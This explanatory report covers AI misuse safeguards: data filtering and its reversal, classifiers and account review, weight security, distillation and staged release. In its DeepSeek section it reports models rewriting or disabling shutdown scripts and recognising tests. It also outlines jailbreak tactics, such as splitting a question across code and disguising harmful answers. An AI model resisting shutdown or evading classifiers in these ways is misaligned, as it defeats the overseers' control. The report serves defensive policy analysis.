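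Fine-tuning can also be very cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use such models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein, and developers usually publish the weights. The researchers, several of them from AISI, removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion weights. The larger models became clearly worse at tasks involving viruses but stayed about as good at most others. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance and cost less than $80 in computing time, even for the largest model. The researchers estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable data.

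Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested a suggestion by Casper and colleagues that resistance might last longer if developers built it in during pretraining. They filtered out medical documents, then used some of them after every 50 ordinary training steps for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. An attacker had to fine-tune their largest model, with about 1 billion weights, on 2.09 million tokens of medical articles before it predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model. After filtering alone, 0.10 million tokens were enough. The advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, from about 3 times as many tokens in the smallest model to 20 times as many in the largest.

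The attacker still needs only a small amount of text, equivalent to about 20 novels instead of one at roughly three-quarters of a word per token. Someone with access to a medical library could get that much without great difficulty. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack, their two largest models also lost their advantage over token filtering on medical exam questions. The method looks promising mainly because its effect grew so quickly with model size, and that trend may or may not continue.

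### Skills that are hard to separate

Filtering works best when a dangerous capability depends on specialised facts that appear in a fairly small number of documents. Much of the biology that worries developers is like this. A model can write good essays and computer programs without having read how researchers altered a particular virus. Even so, filtering can make a model a little worse at neighbouring subjects. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, filtering out medicine also increased error on biology questions, by about a third as much as on medical questions.

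Harmful cybersecurity skills are harder to separate from useful ones. To fix a security flaw, a programmer has to recognise it and often has to show that it can be exploited, which takes the same skills an attacker needs. Many of these skills also come from general programming ability, so a model that has never seen a hacking manual might still work out an attack from its knowledge of ordinary code. A developer could also remove much of the ordinary code from the training data, but few people would want the resulting model. Moonshot tried to weaken Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits, but the model still did well in AISI's simulated attacks.

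Roland and colleagues separated cybersecurity from other subjects in their experiments. But they measured how well a model predicted the text of cybersecurity papers, not whether it could break into a network. Casper and colleagues still list the separation of offensive from defensive skills as an open problem.

Filtering is also a poor way to change a model's tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything. Rudeness takes no rare knowledge, only ordinary words combined unpleasantly. In some experiments, models that had seen less toxic text were easier to jailbreak after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model may need some familiarity with bad behaviour to avoid it, whereas it can't reveal a precise scientific fact it never learned.

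One worry is that filtering might make refusal training harder, because a model might not recognise a dangerous question about a subject it had never seen. Rathi and Radford found the opposite for token filtering. After training to refuse medical questions, their token-filtered model refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model did, and still answered other questions. They think the model only had to tell unfamiliar material from familiar material, which is easier than telling a cruel sentence from a kind one. A model trained with whole documents removed did much worse, refusing harmless requests almost as often as medical ones. Developers who plan to combine filtering with refusal training therefore need to test them together.

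There is also a political objection. *Position* (2026), a paper about the misuse of alignment methods, argues that whoever controls the training data can use the same filters to suppress any information they dislike. A government could have a developer remove accounts of a massacre as easily as papers on viruses. Users of an open-weight model could restore the missing history by fine-tuning, but only if they knew something was missing. Publishing the filtering rules would make such abuse easier to detect, although a very detailed list of removed biology papers could help an attacker find them.

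### Built-in safeguards in closed models

These methods are useful for closed models too. If a user gets past the model's refusals and the host's filters, or a thief steals the weights, a model that never learned a hazardous subject can reveal less about it. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* post argues that refusal training and input filters are plausible protections only while people use a model through an interface the developer monitors, a condition that filtering the training data does not require.

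A filtered model can still use information in its prompt, which is a weakness of filtering that closed developers could put to use. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer of a hosted model could connect it to a library of sensitive biology papers for vetted researchers and give everyone else the filtered model without the library.

Roland and colleagues developed another way to do this, called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). They added small modules to a model and trained each mainly on one sensitive subject, such as virology or nuclear physics. Removing a module takes away most of what the model learned about its subject. A developer could keep the virology module on for a vaccine laboratory, turn it off for the public, and delete it before publishing the weights. Filtering alone would have required training a separate model for each of the five combinations the researchers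 wanted, at about five times the cost.

GRAM also worked better than ordinary filtering when some of the sensitive material was unlabelled. When the researchers labelled only half of the training data, ordinary filtering missed the sensitive material in the other half. The filtered models were about as good at the sensitive subjects as an unfiltered model that had received 85 per cent of its training. The GRAM models were only about as good as one that had received 60 per cent, apparently because much of what they learned from the unlabelled documents still collected in the removable modules. Anthropic, where two of the researchers work, has not tested GRAM on a frontier-size model or used it in any Claude model. It acknowledges that some dangerous skills may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

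### Raising the cost of tampering

Enough data and fine-tuning can undo any built-in safeguard. Casper and colleagues therefore aim only to make harmful tampering so laborious that fewer people manage it.

Computing power is a weak barrier because, as O'Brien and colleagues concede, anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run a few thousand more for little extra money. They put more hope in the difficulty of getting good data. Their attacks and evaluations used fairly harmless datasets and tests, which also cover subjects other than biology and had cost more than $200,000 to make. Dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. The difficulty depends on the subject, however. Maiwald and colleagues used mostly public protein sequences, so they recommend controlling access to the most sensitive data or to the models themselves.

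Once one person has removed a model's safeguards and uploaded the result, everyone else can download it for free. People already commonly share models with refusal training removed, partly because many users with no harmful purpose find refusals annoying. Far fewer people would collect hazardous biology data, train a model on it and give the result away. A filtered model could therefore stay safer in practice than the $100 estimate suggests, as long as nobody uploads a retrained version.

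## What do safeguards around a hosted model add?

Users cannot use fine-tuning to remove a safeguard that runs on someone else's server. Developers of closed models and companies that host open-weight models can both use such safeguards, but users of an open-weight model can avoid them by running their own copy.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer asks a hosted model to find a flaw in a common internet router's software and write code that exploits it. The customer could work for the manufacturer or be planning to break into other people's networks.

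The host knows something about each account holder, perhaps only an email address and a payment card, or perhaps a verified name and employer. It can use this information to turn away customers from some countries or organisations and give others wider access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a scheme for security work in which organisations apply on behalf of their teams, and individuals verify their identity. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit under ordinary access and 92 per cent under Daybreak Blue, the wider access for defenders. However, checking the identity of the person who opened an account doesn't establish who is using it, and criminals can steal or buy accounts.

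Next, an input classifier checks the prompt. It can let the request through, block it or send it to another model. With Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, Anthropic sends requests flagged by the classifiers to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and tells the user. An attacker can try to get past an input classifier by scattering pieces of a question through harmless-looking computer code and asking the model to put them together.

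If the request gets through, the model may still refuse it because of its refusal training. The host can also read the numbers the model calculates internally as it runs. A probe is a simple formula that uses those numbers to estimate whether the conversation is becoming harmful. It needs almost no extra computation because the model has already calculated them. When a check of this kind flags a conversation at OpenAI, the service pauses the answer while another check determines whether to block it.

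An output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. Attackers respond by disguising the answer, for example by having the model refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings. A classifier that checks only the answer may mistake it for a recipe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a single classifier to check the question and answer together.

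The host can log users' exchanges with the model. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic, including that of business customers, for 30 days to find new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. Customers lose some privacy, but Anthropic promises not to train models on the data and to record every time a person looks at it.

Account review considers a customer's separate requests together. The customer in the example might ask about the router's update system on Monday, its use of memory on Tuesday and a few lines of code on Wednesday, and each request might look harmless by itself. At OpenAI, software examines accounts that cross a risk threshold, and sometimes people do too. OpenAI can watch the account more closely, make the model refuse more of the customer's requests, or suspend the account. If the customer runs an app with thousands of users, it can label each user's traffic so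 that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the rest. Someone who loses an account can open another, but has to pass the identity check again.

These steps mostly look for misuse by people. OpenAI also monitors Astra's written reasoning and actions for harmful behavior that no user requested, such as deleting files. This monitor runs while Astra works, so it may step in only after damage has occurred. For some API requests, OpenAI also can't connect one step of a task to the next or pause the conversation automatically.

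### Why most flags are false

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful and the classifier catches 95 of them, but it also flags about 5,000 harmless ones. Only about one flag in 54 is correct, even though the classifier labels about 99.5 per cent of all requests correctly.

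The host can adjust the classifier or add another check. The table compares three arrangements for the same million requests.

| Arrangement | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier above | 95 | 5 | 5,000 | 1 in 54 |
| A more sensitive setting, which catches 99% and wrongly flags 2% | 99 | 1 | 20,000 | 1 in 203 |
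| The classifier above, then a more accurate one that rechecks its flags | 90 | 10 | 100 | About 1 in 2 |

The more sensitive setting catches four more harmful requests and interrupts 15,000 more harmless ones. That trade-off might be worthwhile to block help with a biological weapon, but hardly to block rude jokes. Rechecking the flags nearly eliminates the false alarms but misses five more harmful requests.

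If every flag in the first row came from a different customer, a host that suspended accounts after a single flag would suspend about 53 innocent customers for each guilty one. Repeated flags are better evidence, but some innocent customers are flagged more often than others. A virologist might set off a biology classifier every working day and appear alongside attackers on a list of the most-flagged accounts. OpenAI concedes that acting against whole accounts is a "coarse tool" when the same knowledge has good and bad uses. This is partly why it has expanded its trusted access schemes, since a flagged question about viruses is less suspicious when it comes from a verified vaccine laboratory.

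### Cost, false refusals and robustness

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic built a system much like the one in the last row of the table. A probe reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones, about 5.5 per cent of the total, to a separate classifier. The final decision combines both scores. In December 2025 they trialled the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It flagged 0.05 per cent of requests for refusal, compared with 0.38 per cent for the version Anthropic had described a year earlier. Some of the new system's flags may have been correct, so its rate of false refusals was at most 0.05 per cent.

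The system also used only 3.5 per cent as much computing power as the previous generation of classifiers. Anthropic's earlier version had added 23 per cent to the computing power needed to run the model. If the classifiers used in the comparison added the same amount, the new system adds a little under 1 per cent. Other kinds of monitoring can add far more, and OpenAI's estimate for a monitor that follows what a model does throughout its work was about 20 per cent.

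To measure robustness, testers spent about 1,736 hours trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one attack that worked on most of the questions and none that worked on all eight. The previous generation had let through 13 serious attacks in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, the testers would have found about four in the new trial, so finding only one is encouraging but could partly be luck. Experts working outside the main testing programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version without the probe, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

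Even a successful jailbreak can make a model perform worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks that rely on disguise, Claude Opus 4's score on a science test fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent with one and 32 per cent with the other. Attackers with open weights can avoid this loss by fine-tuning the model to stop refusing, as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss.

The 0.05 per cent figure covers only those weapons. Fable 5's classifiers cover much more, including most questions about biology and chemistry, and Anthropic set them cautiously so that it could release the model sooner. They sent at least one request to the weaker model in just under 5 per cent of sessions, but the rate varied widely between users. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis was switched to the weaker model on about 8 per cent of its tasks, mostly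 science questions, while another firm, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. A biology student could find the model almost useless for coursework even though a novelist might never notice the safeguards. Anthropic later reduced the false alarms for Fable 5.1, but its safeguards still trigger more often than those of Claude Opus 5.

OpenAI made a similar trade-off with Astra. SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards in place, using biology requests it had sorted into harmful and harmless. Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the harmful requests, up from 66.2 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7 per cent of the harmless ones, up from 1 per cent.

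No developer claims that its service is impossible to jailbreak. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, but AISI made progress towards one in a short first trial. Four private companies found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches, which had access to the model's reasoning and the safeguard rules, found new ways to get help with exploits, and the company added defences against them. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It aims to make them so slow and expensive to find that it can catch the attacker before anyone uses them on a large scale. This is a realistic aim for a hosted service, because the host has a record of failed attempts and can fix a weakness for every user at once.

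### DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without guardrails

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) tests the same model with and without guardrails. Comparing a guarded closed model with an unguarded open one would not show how much the guardrails contribute, because the models also differ. DeepSeek released the model on 13 August 2026. Its weights are public, and people can also use it through an API with guardrails.

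DeepSeek commissioned the assessment and paid Concordia AI a fee that was agreed in advance and did not depend on the results. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek had no right to review, change or block the findings. This is about as much independence as a paid evaluator can expect, although Concordia AI may still want future work from developers.

Concordia AI ran black-box tests, sending requests to the model through an API and studying its responses without examining or changing the weights. According to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the report covers 36 evaluations: 16 of capabilities, 13 of behaviour and 7 of resistance to attack. The evaluations covered cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia AI compared the model with DeepSeek's April version of V4 Pro, two other Chinese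 open-weight models (GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3) and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol.

In all five areas, V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models. It could help people find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human experts' scores on some biology tests and might help with tasks such as working out why a laboratory experiment failed. It showed only limited ability to copy or improve itself.

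When testers used jailbreaks that adapted to the model's responses, V4 Pro's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails improved its robustness by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. V4 Pro with guardrails was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models in the tests, but it broke safety rules much more often without them.

Guardrails also reduced how often the model rewrote its shutdown script, from 40 to 12 per cent of relevant cases. Concordia AI urges caution about such results because the model often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested, especially in the tests of shutdown resistance and of harmful behaviour by agents. The drop is probably more reliable than either figure alone, since the model could suspect a test with or without guardrails.

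A test of another DeepSeek model also suggests that such rates depend heavily on the set-up. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group that took no money from DeepSeek, tested V4.1 Flash in October. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests. When it was explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown, the figure was 2 per cent.

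Concordia AI concludes that low dangerous capability does not necessarily mean low risk in use. Suppose a strong model could fully answer 80 out of 100 harmful requests, but its service blocks all but two of those answers. A weaker model could answer only 40, but people run it without guardrails and it refuses half of those 40. An attacker would get two useful answers from the strong model and 20 from the weak one. A ranking by capability alone would not show this difference in access. However, counting answers does not measure how harmful each one is, and the strong model's two might do more damage than the weak model's 20.

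This is awkward for DeepSeek's release policy, published about a week after the assessment. Based on Concordia AI's findings, V4 Pro would belong in the lowest tier, L1, in every area. The tiers depend on capability, so weak resistance to jailbreaks would not raise the model's tier, although DeepSeek's reviewers would still have to consider this weakness in the standard assessment.

Black-box tests also provide little evidence about how a model behaves after somebody changes its weights. The results without guardrails apply to an ordinary downloaded copy, not the worst version an attacker could make by fine-tuning. Since the weights are public, other researchers could test for that. In *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, Stan (2026) mentions an earlier stress test by the American group FAR.AI, which found V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle across high-risk areas.

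### Keeping the weights secret

If someone steals the weights of a closed model, most of the protections in this section no longer apply, because the thief can run the model without classifiers, logs or an account that the developer could suspend. A theft has much the same consequences as an open release, except that the developer might not know about it and defenders may not have the same access as the thief.

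Developers protect weights with both ordinary computer security and measures designed for very large files. OpenAI encrypts the saved copies of Astra, restricts access to them, isolates research systems from the internet and from one another, and watches for attempts to move the weights out. It also limits the data that can leave its systems. A model with as many weights as Kimi K3 would fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte per weight. If a server could send out only 10 gigabytes a day, copying the file would take 280 days, which gives the security team time to notice. A thief who compressed the file to a quarter of its size would still need 70 days.

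Insiders are harder to stop, because some employees need the weights to do their jobs. Encryption offers little protection if someone who is allowed to decrypt the weights is bribed, blackmailed or tricked. Developers can reduce the danger by giving fewer people access, requiring a second person to approve any copying, and recording each use. These rules slow research, so developers have a reason to keep them light until a model seems dangerous enough to justify stricter ones.

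Graded security levels help a developer decide when to strengthen its security. The American research organisation RAND proposed five levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), based on the attackers a developer should be able to withstand. The lowest level is meant to stop amateurs, and the highest to stop the most capable governments when they make stealing the weights a top priority. A developer can tie a level to a capability threshold, as G42 did in its framework, so that protection increases before the model becomes more valuable to steal.

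### Distillation

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, without stealing its weights. The rival sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If the answers include step-by-step reasoning, the new model can learn from that too. Developers also routinely use distillation to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models.

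Distillation can spread a closed model's abilities without its safeguards. For example, someone might distil the model's programming skills and publish the result as open weights, which people could then run without the original host's classifiers or account checks. Anthropic gives this risk as a reason for having Fable 5's classifiers look for distillation as well as dangerous requests.

In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), the companies took billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies accept that distillation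 is a legitimate research technique, but they object to the companies breaking the American developers' terms of use and evading regional restrictions to extract abilities that the developers wanted to protect.

The alleged methods exploit weaknesses in identity checks and account review. The companies are said to have sent requests through proxy services known as "transfer stations", shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked them. Each request might be an ordinary programming question, so a classifier that reads one exchange at a time has little evidence of misuse. A host has a better chance of noticing a new account that immediately uses its full allowance, or the same kinds of questions coming from hundreds of accounts.

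The agencies also claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3, which it unveiled the month after Fable 5's launch. If so, Anthropic's new distillation classifier did not stop it. Other parts of the accusation are less clear. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 first appeared. They may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. Their list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that Moonshot could have run on its own computers, where no account check would apply.

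AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July, two months before the advisory. The article, by Reuters, draws on more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company documents and other records, which show increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output. These records support the claim that distillation is widespread, but not necessarily the agencies' claim that it is the core of the companies' development strategy. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

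The agencies recommend that American companies look for unusual patterns of use, share what they find with one another and with cloud providers, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Sharing information could help most, because a campaign spread across five services may look unremarkable on each one. Altering answers is riskier, because a customer wrongly suspected of distillation could receive a slightly worse answer, build it into a product and never find out why the product failed. When Fable 5's distillation classifier wrongly flags a customer, the customer gets a weaker model's answer and a notice explaining the switch.

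## When does releasing a model in stages help?

In a staged release, a developer widens access to a model one step at a time and decides after each step whether to take the next. For example, a developer that plans to publish a model's weights can first offer the model through a hosted service with every safeguard on. Casper and colleagues recommend this because the developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its safeguards, or its plans, before the weights are public. The European Union's voluntary code for the most advanced models, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), also counts staging as a safety measure. Its examples include limiting an API to vetted users and holding back the weights at first.

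### From internal use to open weights

| Stage | Who gains access | What the developer can learn | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | What the model can do without safeguards and after malicious fine-tuning | Yes, unless somebody steals the weights |
| Selected testers | A few outside specialists | Faults that staff missed or had little wish to find | Yes |
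| Vetted defenders | Organisations that protect important software or services | How much the model helps with real defensive work, and how fast defenders can act on its findings | It can end access, but defenders keep what the model found |
| Monitored API | Any customer who passes the host's checks | Unexpected uses, new jailbreaks and false alarms | It can end access, but customers keep the answers |
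| Hosted fine-tuning | Customers who upload their own training data | What people try to turn the model into, and which built-in safeguards survive | Yes, because the changed models stay on its servers, though customers keep the answers |
| Open weights | Anyone | The results of much wider outside research, but little about private use | No |

A developer can skip stages or combine them. Every stage before the last depends on keeping the weights secure, because if someone stole and published them, the model would be fully released.

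Casper and colleagues also discuss experimental ways to hand over only part of a model. In split deployment, the user's machine runs some of the model's layers and the developer's server runs the rest, so the developer can still switch the model off. But constant communication between the two machines slows the answers, and users might reconstruct the missing layers. Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure chips. A developer could also distribute an encrypted model that accepts only inputs the developer has encrypted. Existing tools can do this for models with tens of millions of weights, far fewer than Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion.

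### What waiting is worth

Suppose that releasing a model brings a benefit of 10, in some unit that measures both benefits and harms. There is a 10 per cent chance that the model has a hidden hazard, which would cause 200 units of harm if the weights were public. On average, releasing at once is worth 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −10, so the developer would do better to keep the model to itself, which is worth 0.

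Now suppose the developer can run a trial first. The delay and extra work count as a loss of 2, and the trial exposes 80 per cent of such hazards. If it exposes one, the developer withholds the model.

| Outcome | Chance | Value | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no hazard, and the developer releases the model | 90% | 10 | 9.0 |
| The trial exposes a hazard, and the developer withholds the model | 8% | 0 | 0 |
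| The trial misses a hazard, and the developer releases the model | 2% | 10 − 200 = −190 | −3.8 |
| Cost of the trial | | | −2.0 |
| **Total** | | | **3.2** |

The trial makes release worthwhile because a model that passes has about a 2 per cent chance (2 in 92) of a hidden hazard, down from 10 per cent before the trial.

If the developer can recall the model, it can stop the harm early. Suppose the same hazard would then cause a loss of only 20. Releasing at once is worth 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 8, and staging is worth 6.8. The trial exposes as many hazards as before, but the developer could also discover them after release with tolerable losses. With these figures, the trial is worthwhile only if the hazard would cause a loss of more than 35.

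The example assumes the developer knows all these chances and costs, which is usually not the case. It assumes the trial does no harm and a withheld model is worth nothing, although the developer might repair the model or keep selling access through an API. It also adds up everyone's gains and losses, while in practice the developer receives much of the benefit and other people bear much of the harm. Above all, it assumes the developer acts on a bad result. If the developer would publish the weights regardless of the result, staging would be worth −12, because the trial would cost 2 and change nothing.

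### A few more weeks for gpt-oss

On 11 July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the open-weight model that the company had planned to launch the following week. He wanted more time for safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, partly because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (quoted in Gizmodo, 2025). Aidan Clark, who led research on the model, wrote that "this one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI could not retire it as it does hosted models (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025).

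OpenAI published the weights in August. It had not opened the model to the public before then, so it had lengthened the internal stage without adding a new one. This suited the danger it was studying, because its own researchers could fine-tune the model to be as harmful as possible. Customers using a guarded service would have revealed little about how harmful fine-tuning could make it.

OpenAI released the model in the end, so whether the extra weeks changed anything is hard to tell. But even a useful trial will usually end in release, as it does in 92 of 100 cases in the example.

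### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic used a much longer stage for Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that it announced on 7 April 2026. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, was 27 years old. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available.

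Anthropic had reason to run a trial even though it controlled the servers the model ran on, because some harms from a hosted model are as irreversible as the release of weights. If attackers had spent a week using the model to collect flaws, they would still have had the list after Anthropic switched the model off.

Glasswing was also meant to give other people time to prepare, which the worked example leaves out. Once users have installed a fix for a flaw, no attacker can use that flaw against them, whichever model the attacker has. If such fixes during the trial reduced the hazard's harm by half, to 100, the value of staging would rise from 3.2 to 5.2.

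The first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On 2 June the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access. By then, the partners could find flaws faster than people could check, report and fix them, so the figure of 10,000 overstates how much safer the software had become.

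Later that month, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models built on the same technology. According to Paubox, an email security company, Fable 5 had extra restrictions on biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 only to Glasswing partners, The Tech Outlook reported in *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In effect, the company ended the restricted stage for most uses of the technology and continued it for the riskiest ones.

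Within days, the US government barred all foreign nationals from both models, citing national security. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* reports that the government first let trusted American organisations use Mythos again. The government then lifted most of the controls after Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered it more early access. Fortune (2026) reported on 1 July that Fable 5 was available worldwide again. The order was effective because Anthropic held the weights, but customers lost a service they had just started using.

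Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Five months later, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated attacks. Judging by those tests, the first Glasswing partners had a head start of about seven months.

### Rules for trusted access

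A trusted-access programme gives selected users capabilities that a developer blocks for everyone else. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue does this for security teams. In October 2026, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into an expanded programme with three tiers: Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. All three offer Anthropic's most capable models with fewer automatic blocks on security work.

According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an applicant must prove its identity, describe its security work and confirm that it has the security controls its tier requires. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days. It works with the US government to review each new top-tier applicant in depth. It can later narrow or withdraw access, and it generally keeps records of use to look for misuse.

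An approved organisation might pass the model's abilities on to people Anthropic has not checked. A security company therefore needs separate approval before it uses the model on a customer's code. The customer may receive a finished report or corrected code, but may not send requests to the model or see its raw output.

Anthropic may reject applicants whose main business is not defence or whose identity it cannot confirm. It also considers whether somebody could force an applicant to hand over access, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. These rules make misuse less likely, but they also let a private company, advised by one government, decide which defenders around the world get the best tools.

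### Matching openness to the evidence

Thinking Machines Lab wants its staged releases to end in open weights when that is safe, which Anthropic did not intend for Glasswing. At each stage, the company plans to choose "the most open option the evidence supports" and use what it learns to decide on the next release. It mentions monitored API access, hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders as possible stages. It recognises that defenders need capable models to prepare, but that wider access also reaches more people who might misuse them. It wants to move through the stages quickly because lessons about defence become less relevant as models improve.

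Thinking Machines has so far faced only fairly easy cases. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company previewed Inkling-Small on 15 July 2026 and held back the weights for more testing. The company published them 15 days later. It published the weights of the larger model, Inkling, at launch. Neither model was at the frontier, so the company has not yet had to decide how long to hold back a model that could do exceptional damage.

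In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose common standards that would tie a model's openness to its demonstrated safety. Most models could remain fully open. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but was clearly useful to science, only researchers with verified credentials could download it. They would have to meet security standards, as medical researchers do when they use UK Biobank data. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox without access to its weights. If none of these options were safe, the developer would not release the model.

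Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to lead the work on thresholds and tests, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. One reason is that developers currently make inconsistent decisions. In 2025, Anthropic treated its closed model Claude Opus 4 as a possible weapons risk, while DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure weapons risk, so the scores don't show that R1 was equally dangerous, but no common test existed to determine whether it was.

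Verified downloads are the most fragile part of the proposal. If each of 200 laboratories had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be about 87 per cent. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and someone posted them online within about a week. Developers should therefore treat a widely shared restricted download as almost as irreversible as open release. Sandboxes largely avoid this problem, but they cost money to run and may not allow every experiment researchers want to do.

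### What a guarded trial can miss

A trial on a guarded API may reveal little about the most serious hazards, because these may appear only once somebody removes the filters or fine-tunes the model. An attacker who expects the weights to come out soon also has good reason to wait for them. If the trial in the worked example exposed only half of the hazards, staging would be worth −2.5, which is worse than never releasing the model. The trial would have to expose at least 63 per cent of the hazards for staging to be better than never releasing.

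Adding a stage of hosted fine-tuning before the weights are released would help. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer doing this will typically not want to restrict the training data, because it wants to see realistic misuse. It would then knowingly host some harmful models, so it would have to monitor them closely. Patient attackers could still wait for the weights, so the developer's own testers also need to attack the model, as OpenAI's did with gpt-oss.

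An API trial is better at revealing problems that appear in ordinary use. OpenAI began withdrawing a sycophantic version of GPT-4o three days after the rollout started. A trial before an open release could catch such a fault while the developer can still correct it for every user.

### Rivals who do not wait

A rival may release a similar model before a cautious developer does. Transformer notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba published open-weight models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable evaluations. As in the Heron example, withholding a model prevents less harm once attackers have a rival's. If the added harm from the hazard fell from 200 to 20, releasing at once would again be worth more than staging, provided the benefits did not also shrink.

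This argument is much weaker before the rival has released anything. A developer that publishes early because a competitor might release first brings the danger forward, and the competitor may be delayed or decide not to release. Even a short wait helps if defenders can use the time. OpenAI's delay lasted only weeks, while the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. A close rival is therefore a better reason to run a short, well-planned trial than to skip one.

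### Who gets in, and when a stage ends

Vetting tends to favour large institutions, which have lawyers, security departments and names that developers recognise. Glasswing's launch partners included some of the world's richest companies. Some of the partners sell security products, so early access may also have given them a commercial advantage. In June, when Anthropic had admitted about 200 organisations, it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

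Starting with big companies made sense because hundreds of millions of people may depend on one company's software, so a single repair there can protect far more people than a repair at a small firm. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, since volunteers maintain much of the code that large companies use. In August it added a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Since October, independent researchers have been able to apply for access to Mythos 5.1, but only in the Defense tier.

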